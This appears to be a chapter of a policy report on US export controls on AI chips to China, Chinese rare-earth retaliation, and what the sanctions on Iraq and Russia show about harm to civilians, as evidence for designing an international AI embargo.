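A Chinese company can also buy through an office abroad. Since 17 November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country, wherever the company itself is. The worldwide rule moved this requirement into a different part of the regulations. When BIS then stopped enforcing the worldwide rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS answered a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026),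 that it had applied all along. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had until BIS told them otherwise.

This widening is modest and stays close to the original purpose, but the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 was much broader. BIS's Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Under the rule, any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed firms, directly or indirectly, automatically becomes subject to the same restrictions (Federal Register, 2025). If one listed firm owns 30% of a battery maker and another owns 25%, the battery maker is covered, although nobody has accused it of anything. The rule applies whatever the reason for a firm's listing, so it reaches far beyond AI.

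BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would mean it received only 245 fewer licence applications. The rule may have mattered little, but it is equally possible that exporters would drop a doubtful customer rather than apply for a licence, as cloud operators have done.

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it to 10 January 2027. Unless the bureau acts again, the rule takes effect again after that date.

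### Rare earths

China has responded to American controls by restricting exports of materials that American and allied industry needs. The day after BIS announced its December 2024 rule, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, infrared optics and ammunition.

China had a stronger weapon in rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the small, powerful magnets in electric motors. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of them and the magnets that contain them. It also barred exports of dual-use goods to 16 American organisations and put 11 on a separate list of "unreliable" companies. Licences came slowly, and within weeks carmakers were short of magnets. Ford stopped production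 at a plant in Chicago for about a week in May.

The United States then cut off Chinese companies' access to chip-design software, among other goods, to get magnets for its car industry. It had allowed China to buy the software throughout the chip dispute. The United States restored access about six weeks later, in early July, after China agreed to speed up its magnet export licences.

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule, China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It copied this reach from BIS, which has long claimed authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and the two governments agreed to a one-year truce, under which China suspended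 the October measures and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. China's April licensing requirement stayed in place.

Retaliation widens the conflict without changing the chip rules, and it first hurts people on the side that imposed those rules. It has little to do with AI's civilian uses. China imposed its April controls in response to tariffs, and its October controls in response to a blacklist covering firms in every industry. It could retaliate this way because it dominates the supply of a material, and it could have done the same in a dispute about ships or soybeans. A small state outside an AI agreement would probably have nothing comparable to withhold.

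### Countries that tolerate evasion

According to Stan, the Commerce Department warns in the November 2026 rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, new licence rules or additions to the Entity List. Import restrictions would turn a chip control into an ordinary trade sanction. Malaysia, for example, might lose US sales of furniture or rubber gloves because a data centre near Johor had rented processors to a prohibited customer.

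It is only a threat so far, and it is easy to confuse with other American trade measures. Nine days after announcing the rule, the administration proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners, including China, Singapore and Malaysia. AsiaOne's *Trump proposes new tariffs on 14 partners including Singapore, Malaysia and China* (2026) gives excess industrial capacity, not chips, as the reason for these tariffs and reports no dates for when they would take effect.

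A coalition would face the same temptation. It can inspect its own members' ports, but if a neutral country lets chips through, the coalition must either accept this or punish that country. Nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem when Abdul Qadeer Khan's network had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai. Evasion through third countries also happens outside AI, but the volume of legitimate trade in AI chips makes it harder to spot.

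### Why BIS abandoned the worldwide rule

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the worldwide rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce it. The five-step argument implies that the rule should have lasted, because chips were leaking and the rule closed more leaks than any earlier measure. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision not to enforce it to a change of administration "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies". BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

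BIS kept part of the worldwide rule and still has authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, wherever those chips are going. The November 2026 rule also restored the older licence requirements for the countries BIS had listed in 2023 and added five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. The controls thus widened from a short list of countries to the whole world, then narrowed to a list somewhat longer than the first.

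The repeal complicates the claim that civilian integration makes measures broad. The chips had legitimate civilian buyers in more than a hundred countries, and those buyers, their governments and Nvidia all objected to the rule. Integration makes evasion easier, so officials want wider rules, but it also makes wider rules harder to keep because they create more opponents.

### The H200 decision

The largest relaxation was for China itself. In July 2025 the administration said it would grant the H20 licences it had withheld since April, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 and that the government would take 25%.

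On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its rules on selling advanced AI chips to China. It had previously reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, refusing them unless there was an unusual reason not to. It now considers them case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 threshold. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit to fit the products it wanted to allow.

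The seller has to meet several conditions before it gets this treatment:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exporting it must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that American customers need for chips as good or better.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
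- The buyer must check its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and the seller must list any remote users based in, or owned from, China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips to confirm their performance.
- The sale must not break existing rules on military users or blacklisted firms.

The first two conditions protect American buyers in a period of shortage. If those buyers bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. Since an H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100, those 500,000 chips would provide more than half as much computing as OpenAI used for research and training at the end of 2025. The conditions screen out military and blacklisted buyers, but they do not distinguish a company that ranks videos from one that trains frontier models.

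The relaxation covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny licences for exports to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Chinese carmaker may therefore find it easier to get H200s for its headquarters in Shanghai than for its subsidiary in Germany, although Western inspectors could visit the German site more easily. This makes more sense as a trade arrangement, in which the United States decides how much to sell, on what terms and with what share for itself. Controls meant only to keep chips away from a dangerous programme would favour the German site.

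Between April 2025 and January 2026, the US government went from refusing exports of the H20 to considering exports of a chip nearly seven times as fast. Chips did not become any easier to separate from civilian industry in that time, so a change in the technology does not explain why the controls narrowed.

### What the controls cost suppliers

In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 chips that export controls prevented it from selling, and missed a further $2.5 billion of sales. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. These sums are large, but Nvidia's revenue in the April quarter was $44 billion. Demand for AI chips outside China exceeded supply, so the company lost the most on the H20, which it had made for China and could not easily sell elsewhere.

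*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors, covers many more firms. It uses data on supply relationships to find American companies that sold to Chinese firms, and counts a company as affected when BIS put one of its Chinese customers on a control list. In the weeks around the announcement, affected suppliers' shares lost about 2.5% relative to an estimate of how they would have moved with the market. The average loss was $857 million in market value, and the total was about $130 billion.

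The study also compared affected suppliers with similar firms over a longer period. Bank lending to the affected suppliers fell, as did their profits and employment. They became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those BIS had not listed, and the study found no sign that they made up for this with new partners at home or in friendly countries.

The finding about unlisted customers matters most for the width of sanctions because it shows that a measure against named firms spread to other firms in the same country through suppliers' own decisions. Microsoft and Slack similarly cut off customers when the law did not clearly require it.

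The $130 billion estimate needs more caution. It relies on share prices in the days after an announcement, which reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. Share prices of companies with Chinese customers may also react more than others to bad news about trade in general, and the statistical comparison only partly corrects for this. The listings include telecommunications, surveillance and military firms, so the figure covers more than the AI chip controls. It also measures harm to American suppliers, while the argument about targeted sanctions is mainly about harm to civilians in the target country, which nobody has measured as carefully.

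The number of people in China using generative AI more than doubled in 2025, the fourth calendar year of the controls. This is a rough indication of the controls' effect, since ordinary use might have grown faster with more chips. But they have not taken AI away from the Chinese public, and Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones. The controls have so far been too weak to show what an embargo strong enough to stop a frontier programme would do.

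### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

China protested at once. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law on foreign soil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry went a little further and promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). That condition allowed China to take no action while talks continued.

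The South-east Asian governments were more accommodating. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that Singapore's digital and trade ministries said jointly that they were studying the details. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) adds that Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get round other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said her government was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres, because it did not want Thailand to be a hub for passing goods to China. Indonesia asked its industry what the effects would be. Indonesian officials had already raided the local office of Megaspeed, the cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips, and found server racks with the processors missing.

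Malaysia had acted before the rule came out. On 13 November its trade ministry said it was checking with customs officers whether imported chips had been re-exported, and whether that was lawful. None of these governments threatened to retaliate. They depend on American chips for their data-centre industries, and their cooperation suggests that pressure on third countries can work without imposing the trade penalties that the rule allows.

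Industry has been cautious. Serene Nah, who heads the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, noted the day after the announcement that the rule was still interim. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS comments. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises them to examine the 12 million TPP limit closely, and suggests that operators with several linked sites consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's. The firm also warns that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal, so operators that thought they had complied may also have to worry about those arrangements.

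Some of the rule's breadth is due to politics in Washington. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual. *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, says the Commerce Department was scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling, and that Trump often takes such steps before meeting Xi. The two were due to meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect.

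The truce was already on a short extension by then. Negotiators agreed to prolong it at meetings in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and both governments extended it by two months in early November. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China will keep suspending its April 2025 controls on the 16 entities, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports the same for companies on China's unreliable list. The United States extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the extension as a pause for further talks. As of early December, both sides' suspensions are due to expire around 10 January 2027.

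### Slide, cycle or bargain

The table shows the controls widening in most years, and Morrison Foerster calls the long-term trend clear, though it has gone "in fits and starts". But step five does not describe a steady slide toward a general embargo. The United States still trades with China in most goods, and in 2026 it was prepared to consider selling China better chips than it had refused the year before.

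A cycle fits the dates better, but it does not explain why some rules lasted and others didn't. Rules that stop buyers from getting round an existing limit have mostly survived, including the 2023 speed test, the checks on chip factories and the licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries. Decisions about how many chips to sell, and how powerful they can be, have moved back and forth with negotiations, lobbying and the prospect of revenue. The Affiliates Rule is an exception, because it closed a gap but BIS suspended it after China threatened the supply of rare earths to get that result.

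The controls therefore look most like a bargain over how much trade to allow, while rules against evasion have accumulated more slowly. Those rules support the argument that AI's place in the civilian economy makes targeted sanctions difficult, but their growth has been moderate. They have burdened chip designers, data centres and buyers in neighbouring countries, but they remain far milder than US sanctions on Iran.

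AI's civilian uses explain much of that accumulation. They provided the market for redesigned chips, the legitimate shipments among which smugglers could hide theirs, and the foreign data centres where Chinese firms could rent computing power. Rivalry between the two states better explains the retaliation, tariffs and suspensions, which all involved goods and companies with no particular connection to AI. It also explains some of the breadth of the chip rules. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the November rule as aiming to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models, a description that fits commercial competitors as much as military ones. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of a struggle over AI for both military and civilian purposes. A government that wants to hold back a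 rival's whole AI industry partly intends the harm to ordinary firms, so it has less reason to look for a narrower measure.

The two explanations can't be fully separated, because AI's usefulness across the economy is one reason the rivalry over it is so intense. But a coalition like the one Scher and colleagues propose would include both the United States and China, which would remove the rivalry that drove the rare-earth dispute and the trade in concessions. It would also remove the pressures that have most often loosened the controls, because a small state facing that coalition would have little to offer in exchange for relief, and its neighbours would have no rival supplier to turn to. Rules against evasion could then accumulate with nobody strong enough to bargain them down, although they would affect far fewer people than rules aimed at China do.

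## What sanctions on everyday goods did in Iraq and Russia

Sanctions on Iraq and Russia are better evidence than the US chip controls of what civilians lose when a coalition tries hard to keep ordinary goods from a weapons programme. The chip controls have been too mild to show this. The UN Security Council controlled almost all of Iraq's legal imports, and its members decided, contract by contract, which goods were safe to let in. The governments that sanctioned Russia in 2022 tried to withhold cheap electronic parts used in both missiles and household machines.

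### How the Council reviewed Iraq's imports

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with it, apart from medicine and, after eight months, food. From December 1996, the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil and buy civilian goods through a UN-controlled account.

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), by the auditors of the US Congress, describes the review process. Iraq agreed a contract with a foreign supplier, whose government sent it to a UN office in New York. The office could immediately approve food, medicine and other goods on a "fast track" list. It passed everything else to the Security Council's sanctions committee, where any of the Council's 15 members could put a contract on hold. A hold was meant to last only while the member studied the goods or waited for more details, but some lasted for years.

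About 60 American officials checked the proposed sales for military uses, and the United States placed about 90% of the holds on contracts. By April 2002 the committee had $5.1 billion of contracts on hold and had approved more than $23 billion since the programme began.

A member that objected to one item had to hold the whole contract, so a few objections could delay a lot of trade. For example, if officials objected to 2% of items at random and each contract covered 30 items, they would hold about 45% of contracts (1 − 0.98³⁰).

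Committee members usually said they had placed a hold because the supplier had not sent enough technical detail or because the goods might have a military use, according to UN News' *Security Council committee places more humanitarian contracts on hold*. In a single week, new holds covered water pumps, generators, laboratory equipment and diesel locomotives. Oil & Gas Journal's *Shift in humanitarian aid to Iraq points to its oil sector recovery* mentions medical machines in another batch. GAO found a hold on $34 million of water trucks. Officials wanted to know how much weight the trucks could bear.

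Some of the objections look far-fetched. Times Higher Education's *Invisible War*, a review of a book on the sanctions on Iraq, says that the United States blocked ambulances because they carried vacuum flasks, which could be used to keep biological weapons cool. The reviewer later saw flasks on sale in shop windows all over Baghdad.

Chlorine shows how the UN could let a dangerous good through. It purifies water, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. The UN supplied it to Iraq, although critics of the sanctions often cite it as a good that Iraq was denied. In 1997 the UN planned for UNICEF observers to help track 2,750 tons of chlorine, check that the designated water plants used it, and see that the empty cylinders went back to Turkey for refilling. Later holds in the water sector applied to tankers, electrical equipment and the protective gear that workers needed to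 handle chlorine, rather than to chlorine itself.

### When one missing part disables the rest

The value of the goods on hold understates the harm, because many of the goods that arrived were useless without them. MERIP's *The Enduring Lessons of the Iraq Sanctions* (2020), by the philosopher Joy Gordon, a leading critic of the sanctions, says that the committee let in medicines but not the refrigerated transport to keep them usable, and a water treatment plant but not the generator to run it. A quarter of the electricity contracts were on hold. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, said that these contracts covered the most critical components and that the holds left much of the equipment already delivered "inoperable", according to the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq.

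Holds also reduced the oil revenue that paid for food and medicine. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to Paragraphs 28 and 30* (2000) found that Iraq had applied to buy $1.1 billion of oil-industry parts, of which $291 million was on hold. Experts who visited the oilfields blamed missing parts for a recent fall in production of 300,000 barrels a day, about 10%. A hold on a harbour dredger left the port of Umm Qasr so silted that large ships had to unload onto smaller boats in deeper water.

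A coalition that tried to make an AI embargo humane could repeat this mistake by exempting hospital software but blocking the chips it runs on. Exemptions would have to cover whole services, from the application down to the data centre, which is the part a frontier programme wants.

Iraq allowed some checking of how it used its imports. The UN withdrew its weapons inspectors in December 1998 after years of obstruction, but its aid observers stayed, and by early 2000 they had made hundreds of thousands of visits to flour mills, clinics and pumping stations. Iraq presumably tolerated them because its oil income depended on the oil-for-food programme. A state outside an AI agreement might likewise admit auditors to its banks' data centres while keeping them away from its frontier AI programme. But those auditors would be less sure how chips were being used than an observer would be about a pump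 in a waterworks, because chips can be switched to other work overnight.

### The Goods Review List

In May 2002 the Council voted unanimously for Resolution 1409, which adopted a Goods Review List, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002). Until then, the sanctions had forbidden every export to Iraq that the Council had not specifically allowed. After the vote, Iraq could buy any civilian good that was not on the list. UN weapons experts, instead of diplomats, checked each contract against the list, and the committee reviewed only the listed items, so it no longer had to hold a shipment of pumps because of one suspicious valve.

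*Over $7 million in humanitarian contracts for Iraq approved* (UN News, 2002) reports that 2,141 contracts worth $5.39 billion were on hold when the system started in July 2002. The experts found no listed goods in the first batch of contracts they examined, so those contracts went through automatically. Gordon writes that UN staff quickly removed most of the holds, which suggests that the committee had been blocking many goods with little military value. The system was tested only briefly because the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003.

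The list solved the problem of goods that were never very dangerous, but it did less for goods with serious civilian and military uses. Its most disputed part covered nine categories, including computers, telecommunications and lasers, and MERIP objects that it also included atropine, a drug for surgery that soldiers can use as an antidote to nerve gas. An AI coalition that copied the system would free pumps, lorries and ordinary electronics from suspicion, but it would have to list AI chips, which the banks and hospitals need.

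The Council also had trouble knowing when it could ease the sanctions. GAO reported in 2002 that Iraq showed signs of still developing weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The embargo and inspections had prevented more than officials realised, but nobody could confirm this once the inspectors had left. This kind of uncertainty keeps sanctions broad, because officials who can't tell whether a programme has stopped will hesitate to release any goods that might restart it.

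### The dispute over child deaths

In 1999 UNICEF surveyed about 24,000 households in the parts of Iraq that Saddam Hussein controlled, using interviewers his government supplied. The results showed deaths of children under five rising from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the improvement of the 1980s had continued. For years, arguments about the sanctions on Iraq centered on that 500,000 figure.

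Other researchers arrived at very different figures. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* and The Nation's *Killing Sanctions in Iraq* cite several of them.

| Estimate | Period | Additional deaths of children under five |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers using a 1995 survey in Baghdad | From 1990 to 1995 | 567,000 |
| UNICEF | 1991–1998 | 500,000 |
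| Blacker and colleagues | 1991–1998 | 380,000–480,000 |
| Garfield | 1990 to March 1998 | 228,000 |
| Mason and colleagues | 1991–1996 | At most 68,000 |

Later interviews and surveys did not support the highest estimates of child deaths in Iraq under sanctions. When interviewers returned to Baghdad in 1996 and 1997, mothers did not confirm many of the deaths recorded in 1995. In *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) compared the 1999 survey with three large surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011, which asked women throughout Iraq about all their children's births and deaths. All three put the child death rate in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000, with only a slight rise in 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 data, either during the interviews or when staff entered the answers.

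Their case is strong but not conclusive. Mothers forget or leave out deaths from long ago, and the organisers of the 2004 survey thought the first round had missed so many deaths that they sent interviewers back to every household. But it is hard to see how three separate surveys could all have missed a doubling of the death rate. Dyson (2006), in *Child mortality in Iraq since 1990*, had argued that mortality rose sharply, but he changed his mind as the new surveys came in.

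The correction doesn't mean the sanctions were harmless. Gordon cites a UNICEF official who reported in 2000 that a quarter of children in the centre and south were chronically malnourished. About 40,000 teachers left their jobs during the 1990s as state salaries collapsed. The 1991 war had wrecked power stations and waterworks, so researchers can't neatly divide the blame among the bombing, the embargo and the government.

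While the sanctions lasted, the false figure did as much political damage as a true one would have. Annan told the Security Council in March 2000 that the UN was in danger of losing the argument about who was responsible for the suffering, if it had not already lost it (United Nations, 2000). A government under an AI embargo would have the same motive to exaggerate and would control much of the evidence. Outsiders can eventually count child deaths by surveying mothers, but nobody has an equally good method for measuring the harm when hospitals and firms lose AI services. A coalition would therefore find it hard to disprove an inflated claim or recognise a true one.

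### Russia and the common high priority list

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union's member states and about ten other governments, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, restricted exports of chips, computers, telecommunications equipment and aircraft parts to Russia. China and most other countries did not join these sanctions, which had no central committee to inspect Russia's trade.

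Later that year the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence research group, published a study of 27 Russian weapons and other military systems that Ukrainian forces had captured or shot down. The systems contained at least 450 different foreign-made components, mostly from American companies. Many were ordinary commercial parts that had never needed an export licence. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, told senators that Ukrainians had found chips from dishwashers and refrigerators in Russian equipment. Russia probably didn't take chips from appliances often, since its buyers could order similar parts from distributors.

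In 2023 the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan drew up a common high priority list of the goods Russia most needed for its weapons. By early 2024 the list had 50 entries in four tiers. The top tier contains four types of integrated circuit, including processors and memory. Lower tiers cover radio and navigation equipment, capacitors, bearings and the machine tools that make precision parts. Each entry is a six-digit customs code, and one code for processors covers both washing-machine controllers and data-centre chips.

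Missile designers had picked cheap, widely available parts, so the governments could not separate military from civilian trade with a performance threshold like those that nuclear suppliers use for steel and BIS uses for AI chips. The controls therefore covered the whole category. In 2023 the United States also extended its restrictions beyond components to many household appliances.

### What happened to trade

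Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers rely on customs records from commercial data companies. The KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics used these records to estimate that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of high-priority goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the controls. Many of the goods carried Western brands but came through China, Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. In 2024 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said that China supplied about 90% of Russia's microelectronics imports.

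Those values don't account for a large rise in prices. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87% on average from 2021 to 2024, compared with 9% for the same goods sold elsewhere. The value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so the average price roughly doubled. If every supplier had charged 87% more, a 10% fall in spending would have meant that the quantity fell by about half. That calculation is rough because the two estimates cover different years and the goods may have changed.

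The price rise affected weapons factories much less than civilian firms. A cruise missile costs the Russian state perhaps a million dollars or more, so its maker hardly cares whether a chip costs $10 or $20. A washing-machine maker has to pass the cost on to customers or do without the chip. High prices therefore direct scarce parts to the military, even without an official order. American and European officials told *The New York Times* in September 2023 that Russia was making more missiles than before the invasion.

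In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry, and Chinese sales of high-priority goods to Russia fell sharply in the following months. But Chinese banks also delayed or refused many payments for ordinary goods, because they could not easily tell whether the electric motors on an invoice were going to a tank factory or a lift maker.

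Russia's civilian industries suffered unevenly. Its factories built about 1.4 million cars in 2021 and about 450,000 in 2022, and for a time AvtoVAZ, the largest carmaker, sold new Ladas without airbags or anti-lock brakes. A shortage of parts was one cause of the drop in production, but Renault, Toyota and others had also stopped work in Russia, partly by choice. Airlines dismantled some aircraft for spare parts. They carried about 95 million passengers in 2022, down from 111 million in 2021, but had returned to the 2021 level by 2024. The economy shrank by less than 2% in 2022, then grew by about 4% in each of the next two years, largely because of military spending.

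### Why missiles are a poor guide to AI

The usual lesson from Russia, that controls on goods with both civilian and military uses hurt civilians and leave the weapons programme alone, does not transfer so easily to AI, because AI development needs a much larger share of the chips it relies on. Suppose a missile needs 100 foreign chips and Russia builds 1,500 missiles a year. Russia then needs 150,000 chips a year for missiles, out of about a trillion sold worldwide. Even an embargo that stopped 99% of Russia's chip imports might let that many through. By contrast, OpenAI's research and training used the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s at the end of 2025, more than 4% of all the AI chips ever sold.

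Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. At eight processors each, they would hold about 8,900 AI chips. Even this large smuggling operation would supply only about 1% of what OpenAI used. German Gref, the head of Sberbank, one of Russia's main AI developers, said in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace.

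Higher chip prices also constrain a frontier AI programme more than a missile maker, because chips take up much of the programme's budget but only a tiny part of the missile maker's. If chips cost 87% more, a programme with a fixed chip budget can buy only 53% as many. A rich government could raise the budget, but it would need billions of dollars rather than thousands.

Sanctions on Russia resemble the AI case in that ordinary firms lose first. Russia's neighbours and trading partners had little reason to enforce rules they had not agreed to. Its most important route around the sanctions ran through China, and an AI coalition that included China would close that route.

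### Ratings of UN sanctions

Iraq and Russia are unusually large cases, but there is a wider record. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, studied every targeted sanction the UN imposed between 1991 and 2014. According to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, its database divides 23 country cases into 63 episodes, with a new episode for each time the Security Council changed the measures or their purpose. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* describes an earlier version with more than 280 variables for each of 56 episodes.

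The researchers rated each episode separately on up to three aims: coercion, constraint, and signalling that the target had broken an international norm. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report the resulting success rates as 10% for coercion and 27% for the other two aims. A sanction that fails to change a government's mind may still have delayed the government's work or allowed more time for a negotiation.

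The ratings are judgements by experts, who had to guess what would have happened without the sanctions. The samples are also small. Even if the Council had aimed to coerce in all 63 episodes, a 10% success rate would mean about six successes, and changing the verdict on three episodes would move the rate by about five percentage points. Most of the 23 targets were armed groups or countries in civil war that wanted weapons or money from diamonds. Only Iran and North Korea were trying to build up advanced nuclear technology. The Consortium studied targeted sanctions, so its main comparison excludes the comprehensive embargo on Iraq. The figures suggest that narrow UN measures often disappoint, but they can't show whether broader ones would have worked better.

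### Deaths under sanctions

The largest study of harm to civilians is Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot's *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (*The Lancet Global Health*, 2025). They used data on 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 to compare each country's death rates in years with and without sanctions, adjusting for worldwide trends, income, schooling, democracy and war. They gave more weight to unsanctioned cases that resembled the sanctioned ones.

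Sanctions were associated with higher mortality at every age, about 9% higher for children under five and 2% higher for people aged 60 to 80. The effect grew over time. Under economic sanctions, infant mortality was about 6% higher in the first three years and more than 10% higher after the sixth. The study attributes 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 to sanctions that the United States or the European Union imposed without the UN, with a 95% interval from about 368,000 to 761,000. US sanctions accounted for most of the effect.

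Countries usually come under sanctions because of events, such as coups or wars, that also kill people. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to account for this in several ways. They found that mortality did not differ significantly before sanctions began, and they used countries' voting records in the UN General Assembly to predict which ones the US or the EU would sanction for reasons unrelated to health. The second test assumes that a government's foreign policy has no other connection with its people's health, but a government that quarrels with the West may also run its economy badly.

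One reason for caution is that sanctions restricting only arms, travel or military aid were also associated with higher mortality among older people, even after controlling for economic sanctions. Such narrow measures are unlikely to cause these deaths directly. Either they scare off banks and suppliers, or the study has not fully removed the effects of the crises that prompted the sanctions.

The headline total also comes from applying an average effect to everyone in the sanctioned countries, so it will be too high if the most populous countries faced the mildest measures. It is 3.6% of all deaths in those countries, which implies nearly 16 million deaths a year from all causes and a population of around two billion. Few of those people can have lived under anything like a full embargo. The direction of the finding is more convincing than the exact number.

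The study found no significant effect for UN sanctions, but Rodríguez and colleagues warn that the data can't rule out a substantial one. The result is therefore only weak evidence that narrow sanctions, the kind the Security Council has designed since the mid-1990s, do less harm. An AI coalition would also include the United States, whose control of dollar payments may be one reason its sanctions do so much harm.

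The study suggests that sanctions kill people by reducing public revenue, cutting the foreign currency that pays for medicine and food, and obstructing aid agencies. An embargo confined to AI chips would do little of this, at least until hospitals and tax offices can't run without AI. The mortality figures are therefore relevant to the second stage, when a chip embargo has failed to stop the programme and the coalition turns to sanctions on banks and oil, as happened with Iran.

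### Whether dependence gives leverage

A defender of AI sanctions can accept most of this and still argue that AI's place in the civilian economy is the reason sanctions would work. If a country uses AI chips and cloud services throughout its economy, its government has a great deal to lose by defying the suppliers. Iran lost little when it lost access to centrifuge parts, and the coalition had to find something else to threaten. If a state rents its computing from abroad, the coalition can threaten to cut off that computing, and if the threat is credible, it might never have to carry it out.

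Economic pressure has won some concessions recently. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule after China threatened its supply of rare earths, and South-east Asian governments that need American chips have cooperated with rules they did not choose. Both concessions were small, though. Suspending a trade rule is much easier than giving up a programme that a government believes will decide its future.

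The threat works only if

q × L > B,

where L is the loss that the government expects to feel, q is the chance that the coalition will really impose it, and B is the value the government puts on its programme. Dependence increases L, but it can also lower q, because somebody earns money from supplying the dependent country. Russia sold the European Union about 45% of its imported gas in 2021, and the EU, which banned Russian coal and most Russian oil in 2022, left pipeline gas out. American chipmakers have already shown, with the H20, how much a supplier can lose. A coalition that would hurt its own companies badly makes a less believable threat.

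Other members and neighbours also lose money from an embargo and can profit by breaking it. Under the Iraq embargo, Jordan bought Iraqi oil at up to two-thirds below the market price, and other neighbours got discounts of about a third. In 2001 Britain proposed compensating countries hurt by the embargo in return for stricter enforcement, but it had to drop the idea because, GAO reports, Iraq's neighbours preferred the cheap oil. GAO later estimated that the regime took $10.1 billion in illegal revenue from 1997 to 2002. The stricter an embargo, the bigger the discount or premium the target will offer to anyone who breaks it, as the prices of Chinese goods in Russia show. A data-centre operator in a neutral country would find sanctioned customers very profitable.

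The loss L is also smaller for the government than for the country. If officials give the programme priority for the remaining chips, the loss falls on firms and households, which may have little influence in an authoritarian state. The harm then has to reach the government through public anger, which the government can direct at the coalition, as Iraq's did with its child mortality survey. If the coalition softens the embargo to spare civilians, it gives up some of the pressure. A coalition that relies on dependence for leverage therefore applies pressure through civilian suffering, which is a side effect of sanctions meant for denial.

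Sanctions also give a coalition less leverage as the target adapts to them. Russian firms found Chinese suppliers, at higher prices, and Iraq set up a rationing system and learned to smuggle. The threat to cut off AI services would probably be strongest before the coalition acted, while the target government could still fear the worst. Afterwards the country would begin building substitutes, and each one would weaken the coalition's next threat.

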